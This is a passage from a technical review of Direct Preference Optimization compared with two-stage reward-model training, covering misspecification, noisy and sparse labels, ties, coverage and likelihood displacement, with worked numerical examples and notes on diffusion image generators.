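In this case, a reward fits the preferences perfectly, and the failure comes only from the model. A different failure occurs when no reward fits people's choices at all. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that reward gaps must sum to zero around any three outputs, so even an unlimited model cannot represent preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

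Gopalan and colleagues' example has three outputs: a middling one with reward 2, the best with reward 3 and the worst with reward 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so it draws each output a third of the time. Raising $\theta$ makes the middling output more likely and the best one less likely, and hardly affects the worst.

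The middling output's implicit reward exceeds the worst's by $\beta\theta$ and the best's by $2\beta\theta$, but the true gaps are 1 and −1, so no value of $\theta$ can match both. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and nearly all the comparisons are between the middling output and the worst. DPO then matches that gap, which puts $\theta$ at 0.1. The policy draws the middling output 36.7% of the time, the worst 33.2% and the best 30.1%. The mean reward falls from 2 to 1.97, and the middling output becomes more likely than the best, although people prefer the best in 73% of comparisons between the two.

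Two-stage training avoids this if its reward model is flexible. With unlimited data, even rare comparisons determine all three rewards. For large $\beta$, Gopalan and colleagues show that the second stage then moves the parameter to approximately

$$\theta \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)}{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

where $s$ is the rate at which an output's log-probability changes with $\theta$, and the covariance and variance are over the reference model's outputs. In the example, $s$ is 1 for the middling output, −1 for the best and 0 for the worst. The covariance is −1/3 and the variance 2/3, so $\theta$ moves to about −0.05 and the mean reward rises to about 2.02. With the right reward, two-stage training can never lower the mean reward, because staying at the reference model costs no KL penalty.

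The table shows how DPO's result depends on which comparisons people make. The last column subtracts the KL penalty, as the two-stage objective does. The untrained policy scores 2 in both columns.

| Method and comparisons | $\theta$ | Mean reward | After KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, nearly all middling against worst | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| DPO, nearly all middling against best | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
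| DPO, nearly all best against worst | −0.20 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | −0.04 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Two-stage training, any mix | −0.05 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

When nearly all comparisons are between the best and worst outputs, DPO raises the mean reward but moves so far from the reference model that the penalty outweighs the gain. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons between the middle and worst outputs exceed about 65% of the total.

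Gopalan and colleagues derive their general results for large $\beta$, but this failure gets worse as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, DPO trained on the same lopsided comparisons would almost always draw the middling output, for a mean reward of 2. Two-stage training would almost always draw the best output, for a mean of 3.

However, this comparison favors two-stage training because only the policy is limited. Suppose instead that the policy is unrestricted but the reward model can score the three outputs only as $u$, $-u$ and 0. With the same lopsided comparisons, two-stage training fits $u = 1$ and ends with the poor policy, at a mean reward of 1.97, while DPO recovers the true gaps and reaches 2.07. If both models have the same limit, both methods end at the poor policy. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained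 Preference Learning* (2025) proves that DPO and two-stage training have the same optimal solutions when the policy class is restricted. The three-output example shows that this holds only if the reward model's limits match the policy's.

Shi and colleagues conclude that either method can perform better, depending on which model is misspecified. When the two models have equivalent limits and neither can express the truth, they find that online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, can outperform both methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise says that the methods' relative merits depend on expressiveness, data and misspecification.

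### Giving the missing reward somewhere to go

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, and the formula for the two-stage step shows why it works. The worst output has $s = 0$, so its reward drops out of the covariance and has no effect on the two-stage step. DPO, however, distorts $\theta$ to fit that reward.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to each output's implicit reward, and allows only those adjustments that would not change the two-stage step. For a single prompt the condition is

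$$\sum_x p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\delta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) = 0.$$

In the example, the middling and best outputs must therefore have the same $\delta$, while the worst can have any. Setting the worst output's $\delta$ 1.5 points below the other two makes every gap fit. With $\theta$ at −0.05, the policy contributes a gap of −0.5 between middling and worst, and the adjustment brings this to the true value of 1. The gap between best and worst becomes 0.5 plus 1.5, or 2, which is also correct. DPO with these extra numbers therefore reaches the two-stage answer whatever the mix of comparisons, and generation afterwards uses only $\theta$.

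For a dataset of $n$ pairs, AuxDPO adds $2n$ adjustments $\delta$, and the condition imposes one equation on them for each trainable weight. Gopalan and colleagues expect far more weights than pairs, in which case the equations generally have only one solution, with every $\delta$ equal to zero, and AuxDPO becomes plain DPO. For large models, they replace the condition with a penalty on each batch and keep the adjustments from shrinking to zero, so the guarantee no longer applies exactly.

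The number of weights also affects how serious misspecification is. If the weights outnumber the compared outputs and affect each output differently, small changes to the weights can match any set of reward gaps on the training pairs, at least when $\beta$ is large. Misspecification would then cause errors mainly on outputs that nobody compared, where a reward model also has to generalise.

Their experiments favour AuxDPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on questions from the same benchmark, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. On smaller models, AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small set of added weights could change, as the theory predicts. But it often beat DPO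 when every weight was trainable too, and the experiments include no two-stage training. The results therefore show that AuxDPO's extra numbers help, but they don't establish that the improvement comes from recovering the two-stage policy.

### Whether a diffusion network has the same problem

A diffusion network uses the same fixed set of weights for every prompt, picture and noise level, so its implicit rewards are only a small subset of all possible rewards. Gopalan and colleagues' formula applies to any policy with this limit if its image probabilities are known. For whole-image DPO, the formula would give the most influence to the pairs that occur most often. Prompts that recur more than 50 times supply over a third of the Pick-a-Pic examples, so a network that could not fit every preference would favour those prompts.

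How much the model has to compromise is uncertain. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has roughly 860 million weights in its denoising network, many more than Pick-a-Pic has pairs, so it may be able to fit the gaps between the compared pictures. But Diffusion-DPO draws new noise each time it uses a picture and applies its loss to each noisy version separately, so the network must fit many more conditions than there are pictures.

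The training procedure also limits which policies the model can reach. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) observes that the derivation of DPO optimises over every possible policy, while real training adds constraints such as early stopping and weight decay. With one pass through the data and a fixed learning rate, the model can effectively reach only the policies within a limited number of updates. Training only a small set of added weights narrows the range further.

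Image reward models such as PickScore are also limited, because they are finite networks trained for a limited time. The counterexample shows that a diffusion model trained with DPO can do worse than two-stage training for reasons other than noisy or scarce data. It gives no reason to expect this in general, and Gopalan and colleagues tested only language models and small artificial problems.

### When the reference model favours the loser

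The KL penalty can leave even the optimal policy favouring the worse output, as the account of the original proof showed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues work out when this happens. The optimal policy gives the preferred output the higher probability only if

$$\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)} > -\frac{r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)}{\beta}.$$

For example, suppose two images differ in reward by 1, and let $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy favours the worse image whenever the reference model favours it by odds of more than $e$, about 2.7 to 1. If the reference model generates the better image 10% of the time and the worse one 90%, the optimal policy generates the better image only 23% of the time.

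Their claim that DPO and two-stage training then optimize different objectives depends on the flawed proof discussed earlier, which omits the comparisons in which people preferred the worse output. With an unrestricted policy and Bradley-Terry data, DPO ends at the same 23%.

Their second criticism of DPO is that it can stop too early. They define an undesirable region of policies that make the winner more likely than the reference model did but still less likely than the loser, and argue that DPO can get stuck there because its updates weaken as the gap grows. The 23% policy is in this region. When the condition fails, the two-stage optimum is in this region too, so DPO can end there without departing from two-stage training.

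The argument is still relevant to optimisation when each pair has one fixed label, because the result then depends on when training stops. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model's log-probability is 50 lower for the winner than for the loser. The model needs an implicit reward gap of 5 to make the two equally likely. At that gap, the pair's weight in the update has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, so training may well end before the model reaches it.

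Such differences are common between long texts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that 45.5% of preference pairs violate the condition. The log-probability differences have a standard deviation of about 47, while the term that should correct them, the reward gap divided by $\beta$, averages only 0.20. That implies a mean reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 50.5% of the time at that gap. Either people would be nearly indifferent between the answers, or the scores are not on the Bradley-Terry scale, in which case rescaling them would change the 45.5%.

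It's also doubtful that the better output should always have the higher probability. A long answer's probability is the product of more word probabilities than a short one's, so it tends to be lower however good the answer is. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* instead proposes measuring whether the policy raises or lowers the probabilities of outputs, relative to the reference model, in line with people's preferences. The optimal policy in the two-image example passes that test, since it raises the better image's probability from 10% to 23%.

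Comparing absolute probabilities raises a deeper problem for images, because a diffusion model assigns densities, which depend on the scale used to measure brightness. Suppose an image has a single pixel whose brightness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Measured by the square root of brightness, the same distribution is denser for bright images than for dark ones. Changing the scale can therefore change which of two images is more probable. It does not change the ratio of the trained model's density to the reference model's for the same image, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor. DPO's implicit reward is therefore unaffected by the change of scale, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues' condition may be affected.

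### Forcing the winner ahead

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), changes the goal. It adds to the two-stage objective a term that rewards the policy for making labelled winners more likely than losers. The resulting loss subtracts a margin from the implicit reward gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(c,x^w)-\hat r_\theta(c,x^l) - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}+\frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right)\right].$$

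The loss on a pair becomes small only after the model exceeds the margin, so CPO pushes the model harder than DPO does, most of all on outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\gamma$ the optimal policy ranks every labelled winner above its loser.

That proof again relies on each pair having only one label. If a pair receives conflicting judgments, CPO's formula no longer gives valid probabilities. For example, with an implicit gap of 1 and a margin of 1, it assigns probabilities of 50% and 12% to the two possible verdicts, which should sum to 100%.

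The margin is also an approximation, because CPO uses the reference model's probabilities in place of the optimal policy's. The bound on the resulting error requires $\gamma$ to be at most $\beta/(2e)$ times the smallest reference probability. Two different answers to the same prompt cannot both have a probability above one half, so the smallest is at most one half, and the $\gamma$ of 0.25 used in the experiments would require a $\beta$ of at least 2.7. Real answers have far smaller probabilities, so $\beta$ would have to be far larger.

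CPO nevertheless did well in practice. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it won 32.6% of comparisons, against 28.9% for DPO. The difference was larger when Yang, Zhang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning Llama on the rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. They then ran both methods on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, DPO's win rate was 15% to 17% and CPO's was 24% to 28%.

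This is good evidence that moving further from a bad reference model helps. It doesn't show that two-stage training would have avoided the problem, since the experiments did not include that method and its KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the same reference model. CPO's advantage also doesn't come only from repairing the condition. A simpler variant of DPO, which treated the reference model as neutral whenever it gave the loser a higher probability, reached 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.0% for CPO.

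The method would be hard to apply to image generators because its margin contains the reciprocal of an image's density. A diffusion model cannot easily compute this density, and the density also depends on the units used to measure brightness.

### Objections to the implicit reward itself

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, want to drop the link between policies and rewards altogether. They judge preference losses against what they call the BT-optimal policy, which draws each output with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. If people prefer one output to another in 73% of judgments, this policy draws the preferred output 2.7 times as often as the other.

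DPO and a broad family of related losses provably cannot both improve a model on prompts where it is poor and leave it unchanged where it already matches the target. This is because these losses depend only on people's choices and on how far the model has moved from the reference model. Suppose two prompts have the same preference rate, but the reference model matches the target on only one of them. The loss treats both prompts alike, so any setting that moves the model on one also moves it on the other.

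The theorem is correct, but it applies equally to two-stage training. Suppose the target probabilities for three outputs are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reference model already has them. With $\beta = 1$, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies each probability by $\exp(r)$ and rescales them to sum to 100%, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. Two-stage training with a perfect reward model would make the same change. The practical complaint is still fair, because using a single $\beta$ for all prompts will keep changing a generator even where its users are already satisfied.

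Hu and colleagues also object that as $\beta$ approaches zero, DPO puts all its probability on the single best output, when they would prefer it to approach the BT-optimal policy. Two-stage training also collapses onto the best output in this limit. Their proof relies on the equivalence, because it first shows that DPO with Bradley-Terry data reaches the two-stage optimum and then takes the limit. In their demonstration, DPO lost all diversity at a $\beta$ of 0.00001. At $\beta = 1$, the closed form for the same problem gives 63%, 32% and 5%, close to the target of 60%, 30% and 10%.

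Another criticism is that when each pair has only one label, DPO's minimum does not depend on the reference model for any $\beta$. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with DPO still resemble the reference in practice, and attribute this to early stopping and similar constraints. A flexible reward model fitted to the same labels would also have no finite optimum. But two-stage training has an explicit KL penalty in its second stage, so if a developer stops training the reward model early, the penalty still limits how far the generator moves from the reference.

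Their alternative, EXPO, comes in two versions. One combines a preference term with a separate penalty for departing from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_c\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big].$$

The other moves the model's own preference rate towards a weighted average of people's rate and the reference model's. Both recover the BT-optimal policy as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and both leave the reference model unchanged where it already matches that policy. Neither derivation assumes unrestricted optimisation, so early stopping cannot invalidate it. But the guarantees still apply to the exact minimum, which a constrained model may not reach.

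On AlpacaEval 2, the averaging version matched DPO's plain win rate of 14.6% and had a higher length-adjusted win rate, 20.3% compared with 16.7%. On a dialogue dataset, both versions produced somewhat more varied answers.

The BT-optimal policy makes sense for three outputs but not for images. Nearly all arrays of pixels look like noise, and they outnumber recognisable pictures by far more than a factor of $e^{100}$. Even if noise had a reward 100 points below that of a good picture, a policy that drew images in proportion to $\exp(r)$ would therefore produce almost nothing but noise. The reference model prevents this in the KL-penalised optimum because it gives noise almost no probability. In EXPO, only the separate penalty can prevent it, and the penalty's influence vanishes as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

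EXPO's preference term is also harder to estimate for a diffusion model. It compares one model's densities for two different pictures, whereas DPO compares two models' densities for the same picture. The denoising errors give only a lower bound on each log-density. When two similar models denoise the same picture, much of the error in their bounds may cancel, but there is less reason to expect that for two pictures with different amounts of detail. EXPO's penalty, however, would be easy to add, because minimising it amounts to ordinary denoising training on images from the reference model.

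## What noisy and sparse comparisons do to the recovered reward

Real datasets have a limited number of labels, and some are wrong. Wrong labels distort both DPO's implicit reward and a separate reward model, because both methods minimise the same loss. With unrestricted models, the two methods still reach the same policy, but *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves this only when the reward-model loss has a minimum. That minimum usually still exists when labels are noisy, but often doesn't when there are too few labels, and the two methods can then produce different policies.

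### Labels flipped at random

The standard model of label noise swaps winner and loser at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply it to DPO. If people prefer an image with probability $P$, its recorded win rate is

$$\tilde P = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,P.$$

If 20% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 90% appears as 74%, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. Such rates are realistic, since *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40% noise in preference data, whether people or language models did the labelling.

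Flips compress large reward gaps more than small ones. If they shrank every gap by the same factor, the damage would be small, because rescaling all rewards has the same effect as changing $\beta$. At this flip rate, gaps near zero keep 60% of their size, while no gap can appear larger than 1.39, since even a unanimous preference becomes an 80% win rate. Suppose image A is 2.20 above B, and B is 2.20 above C. People then prefer A to C in 98.8% of judgments, which the flips turn into 79.3%, a gap of 1.34. But after flips, the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to 2.09, so no Bradley-Terry reward can match all three win rates. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit puts A 0.82 above B and B 0.82 above C. With $\beta = 1$ and equal reference probabilities, the trained generator would produce A 2.3 times as often as B instead of nine times.

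Flipped labels don't change the order of any single pair as long as the flip rate is below one half, because the majority preference stays the same. They also don't change the fitted order of all the images if people compare every pair equally often, since the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks images by their total wins. But the fitted order can be wrong when comparisons form chains. Suppose a fourth image, D, is slightly better than A, but people compare D only with C, A only with B, and B with C. The direct comparison puts D about 1.34 above C, while the chain through B puts A 2.09 above C, so the fit ranks A well ahead of D.

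### Correcting for the flip rate

Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the original DPO paper, proposed a simple defence in 2023, a form of label smoothing. Write $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for the DPO loss on a pair, where $\Delta$ is the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. The smoothed loss gives some weight to the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta).$$

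Chowdhury and colleagues instead subtract the opposite label's loss and rescale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the clean label because the subtracted terms cancel what the flipped labels add. The table shows the gap each loss produces when the true preference is 90% and the flip rate is 20%.

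| Loss | Many noisy labels | One label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.05 | no finite gap |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Unbiased correction | 2.20 | no finite gap |

Label smoothing stops a single label from pushing the gap to infinity, but it makes the shrinkage worse when there are many labels, because mixing in the opposite label amounts to flipping the data a second time. The unbiased correction fixes the shrinkage when there are many labels, but it doesn't stop a single label from pushing the gap to infinity. Its loss on a single label keeps falling by about a third of a point for every extra point of gap, whereas plain DPO's loss levels off. A developer with noisy labels and only one per pair therefore has to choose which problem to correct.

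A third option is to train on the probability of the noisy label itself, with the loss $-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$. With many labels, its minimum lies at the correct gap of 2.20. This weakens the objection of Chowdhury and colleagues, who reject the loss as biased, although its value is a biased estimate of the clean loss.

The correction requires the flip rate, which Chowdhury and colleagues assume is known and suggest tuning by cross-validation in practice. A wrong rate distorts the recovered gap. If the true rate is 20%, assuming 10% gives a gap of 1.39 and assuming 25% gives 3.89. Assuming 30% implies a true preference of 110%, so the loss has no minimum. Even the right rate can fail on a small sample, since nine votes out of ten at a flip rate of 20% imply a preference of 117%. With enough repeated judgments, developers could infer the rate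 from the data. In the example with A, B and C, 20% is the only rate below one half at which the corrected gaps add up.

Noise also raises the number of comparisons needed. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, up to a normalising constant, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the estimation error after $n$ comparisons by a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

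To keep this bound constant, training needs 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The bound describes the policy that minimises the loss, which real training may not reach. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* instead analyses a finite number of training steps. It covers a family of losses that includes DPO and describes how generalisation declines as noise increases.

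### Bias, ties and disagreement

Some labelling errors consistently favour one kind of image. Suppose raters unconsciously add two points to any picture with saturated colours. If an unsaturated image A is one point better than a saturated image B, they will choose B in 73% of judgments. These choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the bias as part of the reward, so the reward gaps add up across pairs and the comparisons alone can't reveal the bias. More labels would only make the estimate of this biased reward more precise, and correcting for random flips would enlarge the error.

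DPO and two-stage training both inherit such a bias, but an explicit reward model gives a developer another place to intervene. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match an explicit reward model's scores. One version is deliberately pessimistic about those scores. The method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision of language models by having small models and people under time limits supply the demonstrations and comparisons. Training on the demonstrations still helped somewhat, but DPO did not improve the models further. Hurried people and weak models probably make similar mistakes on similar questions, which the random-flip model does not describe.

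Ties raise a different problem, because the Bradley-Terry model has no place for them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace it with either of two older models. Rao and Kupper's assumes that people declare a tie when they perceive too small a difference, so the chance of a win becomes $\sigma(r-r'-\alpha)$ for some threshold $\alpha$. Davidson's keeps the ratio between the two images' chances of winning as it was under Bradley-Terry:

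$$P(x\succ x') = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{r'}+2\nu\,e^{(r+r')/2}}.$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$ and $\nu$ to 1, so that equally good outputs tie half the time.

Whether it's safe to discard ties depends on which model is right. Under Davidson's model, the remaining wins still follow Bradley-Terry, so discarding ties wastes data but does not bias the reward. Under Rao and Kupper's, discarding ties makes a gap of 1 look like 1.47 and a gap of 2 look like 2.80, so the gaps are too large and no longer additive. PickScore's training counted a tie as half a win for each image. Under Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$, this halves every gap exactly, which is equivalent to doubling $\beta$.

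Chen and colleagues tested the effect of near-ties on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence, paired the best with the worst as a clear preference, and paired the two closest in quality as a near-tie. When they added the near-ties to plain DPO, with one output still labelled the winner, performance fell at nearly every distance from the reference model, but the trained model stayed closer to it. The theory predicts this closeness, because a true preference of 50% implies a reward gap of zero, which keeps the odds between the two outputs the same as in the reference model. Models trained with the two losses built for ties also stayed close to the reference model, but without the drop in performance.

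When comparisons are anonymous, disagreement between raters can be indistinguishable from label noise. Suppose 80% of raters share one reward and the other 20% have the opposite reward. Where the majority prefers an image with probability $P$, the minority prefers it with probability $1-P$, so the pooled win rate is the same as if everyone agreed and 20% of the labels were flipped. The unbiased correction would recover the majority's reward at full strength and treat the minority's preferences as labelling errors.

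The survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues lists several methods for mixed populations. EM-DPO estimates which types of preference exist and fits a policy to each. MinMax-DPO then chooses a policy that minimises the largest regret of any group. Another method minimises the loss of the worst-off group. Pick-a-Pic's user identifiers would help with such methods.

### One label per pair

Preference datasets often contain only one judgment of each pair, which pushes the fitted reward gap up without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that no value of $\beta$ prevents this, because the closed form divides the gap by $\beta$, which leaves an infinite gap infinite. Even with three judgments of a pair, the fitted gap is often still infinite. If people prefer one of the images 80% of the time, all three judgments will agree in 52% of cases. With more than two images, the fitted gaps are finite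 only if, for every possible split of the images into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

Their proposed solution, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

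IPO's loss penalizes going past the target as much as falling short of it. Suppose the reference model draws two images equally often and everyone prefers the first. A model trained with DPO ends up always drawing the first, whatever $\beta$ is. With IPO, it draws the first 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$, so a larger $\beta$ again keeps the model closer to the reference. In a small experiment with three outputs and one judgment of each pair, DPO converged on a single output at every $\beta$ tested, while IPO with a large $\beta$ did not.

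In exchange, IPO recovers the average probability that people prefer an image to one drawn from those compared, rather than the image's Bradley-Terry reward. Bradley-Terry gaps of 3 and 10 points therefore become almost the same, since they correspond to win rates of 95% and nearly 100%. An image's reward also depends on which images it competes with. Random flips multiply every win rate's distance from one half, and so every gap in IPO's reward, by the same factor (0.6 at a flip rate of 20%), so a smaller $\beta$ restores the intended policy.

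A fully fitted reward model would have the same problem with single labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage training is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model and leave it underfitted. The KL penalty then still constrains the generator. If the reward model learns a gap of 3 between two images, a generator that began with even odds draws the better one 95% of the time after training at $\beta = 1$ and 57% at $\beta = 10$.

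This explanation is incomplete, since DPO training that stopped at an implicit gap of 3 would give the same odds between those two images. The methods differ on all the other images the generator can produce. The second stage of two-stage training samples from the generator and penalises any departure from the reference model in those samples, while DPO evaluates its loss only on images in the dataset.

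### Images that nobody compared

Coverage is the extent to which the compared images include the kinds that the trained model may produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses it to distinguish the two methods. The paper assumes that the compared outputs come from the reference model and that both methods have a reward that is accurate on average over such outputs. It defines global coverage as the condition that no policy gives any output more than $C$ times its probability under the reference model. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, usually with a much smaller constant.

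Global coverage guarantees that DPO's score on the KL-penalised objective falls short of the best possible by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{e}$, where $e$ is the mean squared error of the reward. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. In their example, the reference model can produce two outputs but never a third. A policy can have slightly low implicit rewards on the first two, within the permitted error, and put the leftover probability on the third, which makes its KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

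Two-stage training needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. The second stage would never choose a policy that scores below the untrained generator, so the KL cost cannot exceed the largest possible gain in reward:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

Developers often clip or normalise reward scores, so the assumption is reasonable. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit.

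The separation is real but less extreme for image generators. With fresh noise at every step, no image has a density of exactly zero, so the infinite divergence in the example cannot arise in the same way. The global constant would still be extremely large, which would make the guarantee for DPO almost useless. The guarantee for two-stage training can be weak too. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20, which permits a generator whose images all come from a region that the reference model samples about twice in a billion draws. Gopalan and colleagues, whose own counterexample concerned models too limited to express the reward, also question whether DPO training would ever reach the policy in Song and colleagues' example.

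Experiments with language models suggest that drift from the reference model is a practical problem. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss, measured on the model's own fresh outputs. It needs no reward model or new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Evidently, DPO's $\beta$ alone had not kept the model close enough to the reference. For a diffusion model, the corresponding penalty on denoising paths would be easy to compute, but it would require generating images throughout training, which DPO is attractive partly for avoiding.

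### How many comparisons each method needs

Even with good coverage, DPO may need more data because its policy has to reflect the value of each partial output. That value depends on the rewards of all possible completions and on how likely the reference model is to produce each one, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

Shi and colleagues prove this for a model that outputs two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features, and the log-probabilities at each step are linear in the features, up to normalisation. Write $e_{\text{reward}}$ and $e_{\text{DPO}}$ for the mean squared errors in the reward gaps after $n$ comparisons. In the example they construct,

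$$e_{\text{reward}} = O\!\left(\frac{k\log d}{n}\right), \qquad e_{\text{DPO}} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right),$$

so the reward model's error is at most a multiple of the first expression, and DPO's is at least a multiple of the second. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the first expression is about a third of the second.

The result holds only under narrow conditions. Exploiting the sparsity requires fitting the reward model by searching for the best set of $k$ features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical estimator, with an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. But their lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that much data the practical estimator's bound is larger than $d/n$, which DPO can achieve. The advantage over DPO is therefore proved only for the impractical estimator. When the model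 chooses a whole output at once and the reward is linear in the same features as the policy's log-probabilities, DPO and reward modelling need the same amount of data.

The theorem does not extend to three or more tokens or to dozens of denoising steps, but its reasoning roughly carries over, since a denoising policy also has to reflect the value of each noisy image. Shi and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety and general quality. The explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. If the same holds for images, DPO's disadvantage would be greatest on small datasets, where skipping the reward model looks most appealing.

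### When the winner loses probability too

The DPO loss constrains only the difference between winner and loser, so both can become less likely during training, which researchers call likelihood displacement. In the earlier Diffusion-DPO example, denoising errors that rose from 0.100 to 0.101 on the winner and to 0.104 on the loser gave the same loss as an improved winner with an equal gap. When both errors rise, the model has become worse at producing both pictures, at least by this measure, and the lost probability has gone to pictures that nobody compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO can have the same problem, because it controls the ratio of winner to loser and not how far each moves from the reference model.

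Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove in general that the loss stays at its minimum when the probabilities of all the compared outputs for a prompt are scaled down by a common factor, however the remainder is distributed. They also studied how displacement arises in a language model. One update on a single pair made the winner more likely, made the loser less likely and left unrelated outputs almost unchanged, but it also raised the probability of an output similar in meaning to the winner. After one step on a whole dataset, many winners became less likely. They attribute this to similarities between outputs, which cause an update for one pair to affect the others.

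Displacement can be useful. Song and colleagues consider three outputs evenly spaced along a line in feature space, all equally likely at first. Suppose people compare only the first two and prefer the middle one in 73% of judgments. With $\beta = 1$, a model that is linear in these features fits this preference by giving the three outputs probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred output has fallen from 33% to 24%, and the third has gained because the model extrapolated the trend. A developer would want this if the third output really is the best. But if the line represents colour saturation, and people merely preferred a moderate picture to a dull one, the model has learned to produce garish pictures.

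Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the KL divergence. They show that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective whose penalty covers only the compared outputs. Suppose three images have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 1, with $\beta = 1$, and people compare only the first two. If the penalty covers all three images, the second rises from 30% to 44% and the third from 20% to 29%. If it covers only the first two, the second falls to 11% and the third rises to 82%. The implicit reward gap between the first two images is 1 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same.

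Their analysis covers penalties of the form

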